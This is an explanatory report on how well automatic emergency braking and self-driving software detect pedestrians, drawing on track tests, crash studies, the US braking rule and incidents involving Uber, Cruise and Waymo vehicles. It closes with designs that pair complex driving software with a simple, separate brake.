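| Emergency brake alone | 3 | 24 | 43.5 km/h |
| Planner alone | 0 | 0 | 30.2 km/h |
| Planner and emergency brake | 0 | 4 | 32.7 km/h |

The planner also slowed down when nobody was behind the obstacle. With the planner and emergency brake together, the average speed was 25 percent lower than with the emergency brake alone, though every test included a pedestrian or an obstacle that could hide one. The emergency brake allowed the planner to drive slightly faster, because the car could still brake hard if someone appeared.

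The assumed probability that someone will emerge strongly affects how much the planner slows the car. Choosing that probability sensibly requires knowledge of the scene, since a child is more likely to run out near a school at the start of the day than on an industrial estate at night. An emergency brake does not need this knowledge because it does not set the car's speed, but it also cannot make up for a driver who approaches too fast.

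On 23 January 2026, a Waymo self-driving car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off (NHTSA, 2026). The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 to under 10 km/h) before contact, according to KFI AM 640's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation* (2026).

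At 6 mph, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs another 45 centimetres to stop. If the child had appeared at the same distance, approaching about 1 mph slower would have avoided contact. NHTSA noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and it opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough in those surroundings, according to EVMagz (2026).

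## How often production cars stop for people, and whom they miss

Evidence of how well production cars brake for people comes from track tests and crash records. In a track test, engineers drive a car at a dummy under controlled conditions and measure whether and when it brakes. Crash records cover real streets and drivers but omit crashes that the car prevented, so researchers infer the benefit by comparing cars with and without pedestrian AEB.

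In daylight track tests in 2025, four recent cars avoided a crossing dummy in 18 of 20 runs. But the largest US crash study found that cars with pedestrian AEB had only about 9 percent fewer injury crashes with people outside vehicles.

### Track tests by day and by night

In 2019, the American motoring association AAA drove four cars at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing at 5 km/h. None of the cars warned the driver or braked in any of the 16 runs on a dark track with dipped headlights and no street lamps, according to AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025).

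IIHS introduced a night test in 2022. Its *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, while more than half earned a basic rating or no credit. Eight of the 12 vehicles in that last group had earned one of the top two ratings in the daytime test, according to Fortune (2022). These eight could evidently respond to a human shape in daylight, but not reliably in the dark.

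When IIHS tested eight vehicles on a track, those with radar identified pedestrians no better than those with cameras alone (Streetsblog USA, 2022), although radar does not need light and should help at night. The camera may have had to confirm what the radar found, as in Volvo's system. In the dark, such a car may detect an obstacle but not brake because the camera cannot identify it. If so, a presence check that could trigger the brakes without the camera would help. But the radar echo from the dummy may instead have been too weak to register as an obstacle, and the comparison does not distinguish between the two explanations.

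AAA repeated its own test in 2025 with recent versions of the same four models. The driver held a steady speed until a warning sounded, then released the accelerator within half a second and never touched the brake. Without any response, the middle of the bumper would have hit the dummy. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which the car avoided it:

| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Day, high-visibility clothing | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility clothing |
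|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

With the dummy in ordinary clothing, the cars avoided it in 12 of 20 runs at night. The tests covered only four models at one speed, so they can't give a rate for cars in general, but the improvement since 2019 is too large to be due to chance.

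In three of the eight night failures, the car gave no warning and hit the dummy at full speed. In the other five, it braked too late or not hard enough. By day, the Accord and the Malibu began braking about one second before the predicted collision. At night, when they responded at all, they began 0.5 to 0.9 seconds before it. To stop from 40 km/h, a car must begin braking at least 0.57 seconds before the predicted collision, even if it reaches full braking immediately, so at night the two cars had little or no margin.

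The cars that responded late did detect the dummy, but they may have needed longer than usual to confirm or identify it. Checking only whether something was there, with a sensor that works in the dark, might have triggered a response a few tenths of a second sooner. The three runs without any response are harder to interpret because AAA recorded the cars' movements and warnings but not their software's output. In each run, the car may have detected nothing, or detected something that it did not accept as a person.

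The Tesla's two failures by day had a different cause. In all five runs it warned the driver more than two seconds before the predicted collision, so it had detected the dummy, but the automatic brake never came on. When the driver released the accelerator, the electric motor slowed the car, which gave the dummy time to walk roughly half a metre farther. In three runs the dummy cleared the car by 14 to 22 centimetres, and in the other two the car hit it at about 26 km/h. The software may have predicted that the dummy would get clear. If so, a presence check would not have helped, because the error was in the prediction.

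Commercial vehicles do worse than cars. In October, IIHS (2026) rated cargo vans and heavy pickups for the first time, using the same pedestrian test as for passenger vehicles. Marginal and poor ratings were common, but two vans, the Chevrolet BrightDrop 400 and the Rivian RCV-Delivery 500, earned good ratings.

### High-visibility clothing

Clothing that makes pedestrians easier for drivers to notice can make them harder for automatic emergency braking to recognise. IIHS and its data institute reported this in January 2025 after testing a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Only the Subaru consistently avoided hitting the pedestrian dummy.

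AAA dressed its dummy in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective strips, an outfit that many US road workers wear and that experiment did not specifically cover. In daylight, the outfit did not worsen the cars' performance. At night, the Accord responded in three of five runs when the dummy wore ordinary clothing, but in none when it wore the reflective outfit. The Malibu and the Tesla did slightly better with the reflective outfit than with ordinary clothing, and the Camry avoided the dummy every time.

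Five runs per condition are very few. If the Accord responded in three of its ten night runs and clothing made no difference, all three would fall among the ordinary-clothing runs one time in twelve. The Malibu's improvement from one success to three could easily be chance too. The Accord's result is more credible because IIHS had already found a problem with other cars.

AAA does not say whether a car that failed to respond had missed the dummy or misclassified it. The Accord braked for the same outfit in all five daytime runs, so the colour and cut of the clothes alone did not stop it from braking. At night, reflective strips send the headlight beam back towards the car, and the camera may record a few bright bands in place of a human outline. The system would then have failed to identify a person even though the bands were easy to detect. Nobody can confirm this explanation without access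 to the system's internal data. If it is right, a radar or stereo check for a solid object could have made the car brake, but only if the car were allowed to brake for an object it had not classified.

### What crash records show

The first broad US estimate of pedestrian AEB's effect on crash risk came from IIHS. Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, compared vehicles with and without pedestrian AEB among models that offered it as an option. The data included nearly 1,500 crashes and vehicles from model years 2017 to 2020, according to SlashGear's *Tougher auto-braking test may send automakers back to the drawing board*.

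Cicchino used two methods, one of which counted pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year (one vehicle insured for one year). The other, called quasi-induced exposure, compared pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the system cannot affect. According to DriveSmartBC's summary, pedestrian crashes fell by 25 to 27 percent overall, and those with injuries fell by 29 to 30 percent.

PARTS, the partnership of carmakers and the US regulator, has since applied the second method to a much larger set of data. It linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles of model years 2015 to 2023 to police reports from 16 states. The comparison crashes were those in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. Pedestrian AEB has no influence on these, so their number indicates how much the cars were on the road. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness* (2025) gives these counts:

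| | Frontal injury crashes with people outside vehicles | Struck from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pedestrian AEB | 4,168 | 290,485 | 14.3 per 1,000 |
| Without | 12,883 | 660,072 | 19.5 per 1,000 |

The ratio is 26 percent lower for the cars with the system. But those cars are newer on average, and newer cars have fewer crashes for other reasons. After PARTS adjusted for model year, driver, road and vehicle type, the reduction was 9 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 3 to 14 percent).

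So the estimate depends heavily on the adjustment. Few recent cars lack AEB, which leaves little to compare them with, and PARTS assumed that the trend across model years 2015 to 2019 continued to 2023. If it didn't, the 9 percent estimate is wrong. Cicchino avoided some of this difficulty by comparing vehicles of the same models, but buyers who pay extra for a safety feature may also drive more carefully. PARTS also counted cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, whom some of the systems may not have been designed to detect. It is unclear how much each difference contributes to the gap between the two studies.

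Using the same method and data, PARTS found that AEB reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 49 percent, so the method can detect a large effect. Automatic braking for pedestrians has so far prevented a much smaller share of the crashes it is meant to prevent.

Late braking should also make the remaining crashes less severe. If it often turned serious injuries into minor ones, the most severe crashes would show the largest reduction. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) gives the following estimates:

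| Crashes with people outside vehicles | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 8.5% | 3.6–13.2% |
| Moderate injury or worse | 7.9% | 2.1–13.3% |
| Serious injury or death | 10.0% | 1.5–17.8% |

The differences between the rows are well within the uncertainty, so the data do not show the extra benefit for severe crashes, though they are too few to rule it out. Even the upper end of the last interval is below the 24 percent reduction in deaths that Volvo's engineers forecast for their first system, and far below the 84 to 87 percent that Haus and colleagues calculated for a system with perfect sensors.

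Cars that do well on a track prevent so few crashes for several reasons. The test driver never brakes, whereas real drivers already avoid most people who cross in plain view at walking pace. The remaining crashes are harder to prevent because more of them involve a person who appeared late or whom neither the driver nor the car could see. Many of the cars in the crash records are also old. The records end in September 2023, and they cover the same period as the cars AAA tested in 2019, which did not respond to the dummy at night. PARTS had no record of whether the system was switched on.

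Newer systems may be more effective. PARTS's estimates were higher for model years 2020 to 2023 than for 2015 to 2019, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065 in the first study).

### Darkness, speed and turning

Cicchino found large differences between conditions. IIHS and HLDI's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022) puts the reduction in pedestrian crash risk at 32 to 33 percent in daylight or under street lighting, and at zero in the dark without street lighting. This gap is serious because more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022).

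PARTS did not find the same pattern. Its first two studies detected no difference by light, though PARTS warned that it might have had too few crashes to do so. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) took another approach and examined what share of the cars in each kind of crash had pedestrian AEB:

| Light | Share in crashes with people | Share in cars struck from behind |
|---|---|---|
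| Daylight | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Dark, street lighting | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| Dark, no street lighting | 22.4% | 28.9% |

Cars with the system are under-represented in crashes with people in all three rows, and to a similar degree. If the system worked by day but not on unlit roads, the two shares would differ in the first row and match in the last. PARTS does not treat these shares as a measure of effectiveness, and they are not adjusted for model year, but the lack of adjustment should distort the day and night figures about equally.

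The shares fit poorly with a system that prevents a third of crashes by day and none on unlit roads. They could fit one that prevents 9 percent by day and none in the dark, because such a small difference would be hard to detect among only 804 crashes on unlit roads. This evidence and the track tests suggest that darkness was a major weakness of older systems and remains one for some current cars, but it is uncertain how many deaths result from it.

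Cicchino also found no reduction on roads with speed limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more. PARTS did not identify a difference by speed limit. A car at 50 mph needs about 42 metres to stop on a dry road with a half-second delay, so it has to respond 1.9 seconds before it would hit the pedestrian. Some systems were not designed to work at such speeds; Volvo's first responded to pedestrians only up to 80 km/h. A presence check could detect a pedestrian earlier, but designers would have to let it brake at speeds where a bridge is hard to distinguish from a stopped lorry and a false stop is most dangerous.

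Cicchino also found no evidence of a benefit when the car was turning, and PARTS did not test turning as a factor. If the person is outside the camera's view during the turn, the camera cannot detect any obstacle there, so checking for presence instead of identity would help only if another sensor covered the spot. If the system still predicts a straight path, it may identify the person correctly but not predict a collision. Sensors with a wider view and better prediction of the car's path would help more than either kind of check.

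### Children, teenagers, older people and skin tone

The 2026 PARTS study also compared the ages of the people whom cars hit. Overall, 25.2 percent of the cars in these crashes had pedestrian AEB. A higher share for one age group could mean that the system works less well for it:

| Age of the person hit | Share of cars with pedestrian AEB | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 23.0% | 61 |
| 4–9 | 20.6% | 233 |
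| 10–14 | 26.1% | 429 |
| 15–19 | 29.3% | 618 |
| 20–64 | 24.0% | 4,698 |
| 65 and over | 28.8% | 1,280 |

Another 128 crashes involved a minor accompanied by an adult.

Teenagers and older people stand out. PARTS could not explain the result for teenagers but suggested that they may behave in riskier ways and give the sensors less time. If so, the system had too little time to detect an obstacle and identify a person, and detecting an obstacle without identifying it would help only to the extent that it was faster. Older people usually walk slowly, which should give a car more time, so their high share needs another explanation. It might reflect who drives newer cars where older people walk. Rear-end crashes offer no age comparison because they involve no pedestrians.

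These figures show no sign that the system misses small children more often than adults, despite their shorter height. Cars with the system were less common than average in crashes with children under ten. But with 233 crashes in the 4–9 group, the true share involving cars with the system could be anywhere from about 15 to 26 percent, so a modest disadvantage for small children is still possible.

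Research on bias in pedestrian detection has mostly tested software on stored pictures, not production cars. These tests have found that detectors miss children more often than adults, but results for darker skin are less consistent. A detector that misses someone in a picture has failed to recognize a human shape, but a car with radar or lidar might still detect an obstacle. A production car that requires a camera to confirm every pedestrian could have the same weakness as the software. The PARTS studies did not include skin tone as a factor, and AAA used a single adult dummy, so neither can show whether cars on the road respond differently to people by skin tone.

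### What the law requires

The US rule, FMVSS 127, is much harder to meet than AAA's test. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that cars must respond to vehicles ahead at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) and to pedestrians at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). They must also avoid contact altogether in a series of tests at increasing speeds.

A car travelling at 45 mph needs about 35 metres to stop on a dry road, including a half-second delay, so it must trigger the brakes about 1.8 seconds before it would hit someone. At that moment, a person walking at 5 km/h towards the middle of the car is still about 1.6 metres outside its path. At 45 mph, the car can therefore avoid contact only if it predicts that the person will keep walking.

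The rule dates from May 2024. That November, NHTSA responded to petitions against it. The agency corrected an error in the test with a partly hidden pedestrian and clarified how cars must warn the driver, but denied the other requests. Litigation and a regulatory freeze under the Trump administration then left carmakers unsure whether, when and in what form the rule would apply, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

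On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. In preliminary government tests, model year 2025 cars had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA argues that more time will prevent carmakers from fitting systems that are not ready. The proposal would also clarify how much test speeds may vary and add a procedure to check that a car detects faults in its own braking system and alerts the driver.

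Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, criticises the delay as unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). It argues that the industry already had more than five years to comply and that 90 percent of new cars have some form of AEB. The group finds the decision hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the introduction of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking. It cites NHTSA's estimate that the rule will save hundreds of lives a year and asks the agency not to weaken the requirements.

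The 90 percent figure is weak evidence that carmakers could meet the original deadline, because a car can have AEB and fall far short of the standard. AAA's results support NHTSA on that point, since two of the four cars hit the dummy in most of their night runs at only 25 mph. But the results do not show that carmakers need two more years. The Camry avoided the dummy in all 20 of its runs, by day and by night, although stopping from 45 mph takes more than three times the braking distance of stopping from 25 mph.

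The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 has required new types of car to brake automatically for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2024, and all new cars since July 2026. UN Regulation 152 sets the performance requirements for pedestrian braking at speeds from 20 to 60 km/h. At the upper end of that range, it allows the car to hit the pedestrian at reduced speed, much as US carmakers had asked NHTSA to do.

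## Self-driving cars: full interpretation and a separate simple brake

A self-driving car sometimes has to stop even when nothing solid is in its way. When a US school bus loads children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, other drivers must stop, even if the lane beside the bus is empty. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US crashes, has been monitoring driverless cars that break this rule. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that drove past a bus loading students in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026.

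Waymo recalled its software over this fault in December 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents reported happened after the date when Waymo said the new software was fully deployed. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so an emergency brake would probably have had nothing to respond to.

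Roadworks cause similar trouble, because a closed ramp may be clear road, and a car that only looks for obstacles would drive onto it. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways after what the company called encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

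Driving requires understanding the scene. An emergency brake only has to stop the car when the rest of the software has made a mistake, and it would be a poor safeguard if it depended on the interpretation that had just failed.

### Tempe: seen for 5.6 seconds

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel. She was walking from left to right across its path, well away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software made of her:

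| Time before impact | Car's speed | Class assigned | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
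| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, but that alone need not have mattered, because radar and then lidar had detected her more than five seconds before impact. The problem was how the software used an object's class to predict its path. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software normally assumed a goal for every class other than "unknown". For example, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It then combined this goal with the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

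Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It then treated her as a new object with no measurable speed and predicted that she would stay where she was. If the class stayed the same until the next measurement, the software used the assumed goal and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's path, although she was walking towards it the whole time.

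At 1.5 seconds, with the object partly in the car's lane, the software planned a path around it to the right, the direction in which she was walking. Three tenths of a second later that path no longer worked, and the software detected an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms, and it expected the operator to take over during that second.

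After that second, the car still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to reduce the impact, so it sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, looked up about one second before impact and started to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing factor.

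### What braking at 1.5 or 1.2 seconds would have done

Calculated from its recorded speeds, the car was about 28 metres from the point of impact 1.5 seconds before the collision and about 22 metres away at 1.2 seconds. It was already slowing a little for a planned right turn. Police tests found that the car could brake at 0.92 g (9.0 m/s²) on that road.

The car was moving at 19.6 metres per second 1.5 seconds before impact. With the brakes fully on, it needed 19.6² / (2 × 9.0), or about 21 metres, to stop. The brake response and build-up that Haus used add the equivalent of 0.35 seconds without braking, or another 7 metres. The car would therefore have stopped after 28 metres, at about the point of impact. It would also have arrived a second later, giving her time to walk on.

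At 1.2 seconds, the same calculation leaves only 15.5 metres for braking. The car would have hit her at about 22 mph (35 km/h), with less than a third of the energy of the real impact.

Uber's software could not have used the brakes this way even without the one-second delay. It limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and, more importantly, let it build up by only 5 m/s² each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach:

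| Braking begins | Impact speed with the car's full braking | Impact speed within Uber's limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s before impact | About 0 | 30 mph |
| 1.2 s before impact | 22 mph | 35 mph |

The speeds in the last column are calculated as if the brakes responded instantly, so the real speeds would have been higher. To stop in time within its own limits, the car had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. At that moment, the software classified the object as a bicycle traveling along the next lane.

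### Tracking was missing, and it needed no label

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software detected something partly in the car's lane. A brake that responded to any solid object in the path could have acted on that detection, but barely in time. Waiting for further measurements to confirm the object would have made the braking too late.

Continuous tracking would have given more warning. The woman entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact and crossed that lane and about half of the next, walking roughly 6.2 metres at a brisk but fairly ordinary 1.6 metres per second. By 2.5 seconds before impact, the sensors had been recording her position for three seconds. A straight line through those positions would have led into the car's lane, whether the system classified her as a person, a bicycle or an unknown object.

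In Uber's design, a steady and correct label would also have helped, because the software would have kept the pedestrian's earlier positions. It could predict a path across the road for someone away from a crosswalk, but only from observed movement and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed.

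The crash is therefore strong evidence that tracking should not depend on identity, but weaker evidence that identity is useless. Uber also changed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, then replayed the sensor data from the crash. According to the company, the new version classified the pedestrian correctly 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Braking from that point, the car could stop with a deceleration of about 2.6 m/s², which passengers would notice but would not throw them forward. Correct interpretation thus allows a gentle stop, and the simple brake is a backup that stops the car abruptly if interpretation fails.

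### The brake that Uber had switched off

The XC90 came with Volvo's own AEB, which could respond to pedestrians and cyclists but switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake controller had no rule for which system's commands took priority if both sent them.

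Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk, varying her speed and crossing angle. In the simulation, its system triggered the brakes 1.4 seconds before impact. The car slowed enough for her to walk out of its way in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

These results are probably somewhat optimistic. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo specified its pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when the brakes would have triggered. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle, under conditions that replicated the crash. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

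Volvo's system classified pedestrians before braking, so its success would support adding a separate brake, but not one that brakes without identifying the obstacle. It had an advantage over Uber's software because it did less. It did not have to predict where a bicycle in the left lane was going, and it was not programmed to wait a second for the driver.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with Volvo's AEB switched on. It moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority.

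### When stopping is not enough

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows the limits of judging a system only by whether it brakes. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging the woman underneath it about 6 metres at up to roughly 7 mph.

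Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, and published both in January 2024. The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and the car was designed to move out of traffic after a side impact. One camera showed the woman's legs after the collision. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them.

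The four premises for braking on detection alone apply to the seconds before a collision, so they do not cover this case. A stationary car must determine whether it is safe to move, and an obstacle in front of the bumper is only one reason it might not be. The woman was below and behind most of the area that a forward-looking braking system monitors.

Better interpretation would have helped, since a driver who had just hit someone would get out and look. A simple rule that the car must stay still after any collision until a person has checked would also have helped. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that the car would remain stationary after crashes of this kind. A car can follow such a rule without identifying what it hit, but it sometimes needs information about its surroundings, because stopping on a railway crossing is unsafe.

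### Deciding that an obstacle does not matter

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden telephone pole at 8 mph. According to Waymo's recall report, three conditions had to coincide: the pole stood within the roadway, with no hard edge on the map between it and the drivable surface; it was in the car's intended path; and the software had given it a low "damage score", an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do.

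This collision did come from a judgement about what kind of thing the object was. The score is meant to estimate M, the harm that braking would prevent, for each object. Without something like it, a self-driving car would stop for every drifting leaf and plastic bag. But detecting a solid object doesn't help if the object gets a low score. A separate brake that measured only height and position would have stopped for the pole, since a car at 8 mph can stop in less than 3 metres, including a half-second delay. Waymo recalled 672 cars, raised the scores for pole-like objects and added hard edges to its maps.

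In May 2025, Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars because their earlier software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. This recall gives less clear support for a separate brake. The software may have detected a barrier and dismissed it, as with the pole, or it may have missed the barrier, since a chain hung across a driveway returns few lidar points and fills few pixels. A brake that responds to any detected obstacle would fix the first fault, but it would not fix a failure to detect the barrier.

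### A child between stopped cars

A Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 with no apparent error in identifying or tracking anyone. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, while in the company's model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

If both car and driver brake at 8 m/s², the difference between those two impact speeds corresponds to 2 metres of braking. At 17 mph, that means the car started braking about a quarter of a second before the model driver. This is a plausible advantage for a system that monitors the road continuously, but the comparison assumes that the human would also have approached at 17 mph.

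NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a fuller account of the scene, based partly on video. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane, beside the school. The nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, moved to its front and crossed quickly behind the large SUV ahead. The Waymo car hit her near its right headlight. She had come from the left, so she had almost crossed the car's width, and a slightly slower approach might have let her get clear.

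The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The earlier estimate that 1 mph less would have avoided contact suggests that a car still doing 15 mph would have stopped in time. The regulator's investigation will examine the car's caution, how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools, and what this one did after the impact. It covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). NTSB is investigating separately and had not determined a probable cause as of March 2026.

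Police at first reported no injuries, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). Federal records show one earlier case of a Waymo car making contact with a child, as KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports.

No emergency brake, simple or elaborate, could have done much better here once the girl appeared. A larger improvement would have had to come from the approach speed, which depends on scene understanding.

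### A simple checker that can overrule the driver

Tempe and the Phoenix pole suggest giving a self-driving car both full interpretation and a brake that does not rely on it. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the general method, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It combines a complex controller, which performs well but is too complicated to prove safe, with a simple one that engineers can verify. It works as follows:

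1. Engineers calculate the set of states from which the simple controller can still bring the machine to safety.
2. The complex controller runs the machine as long as it stays within that set.
3. If the machine is about to leave the set, a switch gives control to the simple controller.

Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose flight control system has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the well-understood control laws of the older 747. The method is attractive because nobody has to prove the complex part correct. The safety argument depends on the simple controller, the switch and the measurements they both use.

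For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the simple controller is full braking, and the set of safe states follows from the stopping distance:

distance to the obstacle > vt + v²/2a

At 50 km/h, with a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², the simple brake must act 19 metres from an obstacle to stop in time. A main system that brakes comfortably, at 3 m/s², starts 39 metres away. In the 20 metres between, the main system can interpret the scene and revise its decision without the simple brake intervening.

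The checker should then not intervene during an ordinary stop, provided the car plans to stop far enough from the obstacle. Suppose it plans to stop with its bumper just touching. At about 17 km/h it is 3.8 metres away, and the formula also requires 3.8 metres, because the half-second delay accounts for most of the required distance at low speed. The checker would then brake hard during a normal stop. If the main system always aims to stop at least 60 centimetres short, the car never gets closer than the formula allows.

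The calculation is harder for moving people, because the formula guarantees a stop only for an obstacle that is already in the car's path or whose arrival the checker can predict. If the checker has to allow for everyone who could step out, the car will hardly move on a busy street. If it assumes that people keep walking in a straight line, it can no longer rule out a collision.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, uses a similar separate layer. Zoox says its collision avoidance system runs in parallel with the main driving software, checks the vehicle's intended path for obstacles and can stop the vehicle if a collision is imminent. The system relies partly on direct geometric checks of the sensor data, so it does not have to wait for the main software to classify an object.

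A separate simple brake in a self-driving car has an advantage over AEB in an ordinary car because the main software can send it the car's planned path. It need not brake for a car parked on a bend if the planned path curves past it. This removes one of the main sources of false braking without requiring the brake to identify the obstacle.

### Adding interpretation to the brake

*Dual-AEB* (2024) describes a research system that takes nearly the opposite approach. The paper argues that conventional AEB copes badly with unusual situations because it recognises only a fixed list of road users. The system keeps a rule-based brake for quick responses and adds a large vision-language model to judge the scene as a whole.

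The two parts suit different amounts of warning. The driving models timed in *Trailblazer-F* needed about one to five seconds per decision. In Santa Monica, the braking lasted only about 0.6 seconds, so a language model could not have answered in time. In Tempe, it would have had more than five seconds, enough for at least one answer and perhaps several. A person pushing a bicycle across a dark road is also an unusual scene, which might confuse a detector with a short list of classes.

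Which part can overrule the other matters more than how capable either one is. If the language model can only request additional braking, the fast rule still protects against everything it could detect before, so the model may cause false stops but cannot cause missed ones. If the model can also cancel the fast rule, for instance because it classifies an object as harmless, the car is again exposed to the error that sent a Waymo car into a telephone pole. Designers will be tempted to allow cancelling because it would reduce false braking.

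A cautious compromise is to let the slow interpretation change the car's speed and let the simple rule decide whether to brake in the last second. A model that recognises a school run could slow the car to 10 mph well before any child appears. The planner by Schratter and colleagues similarly slowed the car when an obstacle blocked its view.

### Shared sensors, conflicting commands and false stops

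A second layer helps only when it does not fail together with the first. Suppose the main software misses one real obstacle in 1,000 and the simple brake misses one in 20. If their errors are unrelated, they both miss the same obstacle one time in 20,000. But if they use the same lidar, and half of the main software's misses happen because the lidar never registered the obstacle, the brake misses those obstacles too. Together they then miss at least one obstacle in 2,000, even if the brake's own software is perfect.

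Separate sensors reduce this problem but add hardware and, as Uber and Volvo found, can interfere with each other. The same conditions can impair even fully separate sensors, as when a low sun dazzles both systems' cameras. In Tempe, though, shared sensors would have been good enough, because the radar and lidar had measured the woman's position and only the later processing went wrong.

The two systems may also issue incompatible commands. A tyre can supply only a limited combination of braking and sideways force. On a road that allows 9 m/s² in total, a car braking at 8 m/s² has √(9² − 8²), or about 4.1 m/s², left for steering. If the main software is already swerving around an obstacle at 5 m/s² and the simple brake intervenes at 8 m/s², the car cannot do both and may slide into the obstacle it was avoiding.

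The simplest solution is for the car to follow whichever system commands harder braking, and for the main software to plan its swerves with that in mind. That would have been right in Tempe, where the planned swerve followed the woman across the lane. According to the NTSB, Uber and Volvo instead made it depend on the circumstances which system had priority. This may avoid some bad interventions, but it moves part of the difficult judgement into the switch, which has to be simple for Sha's method to work.

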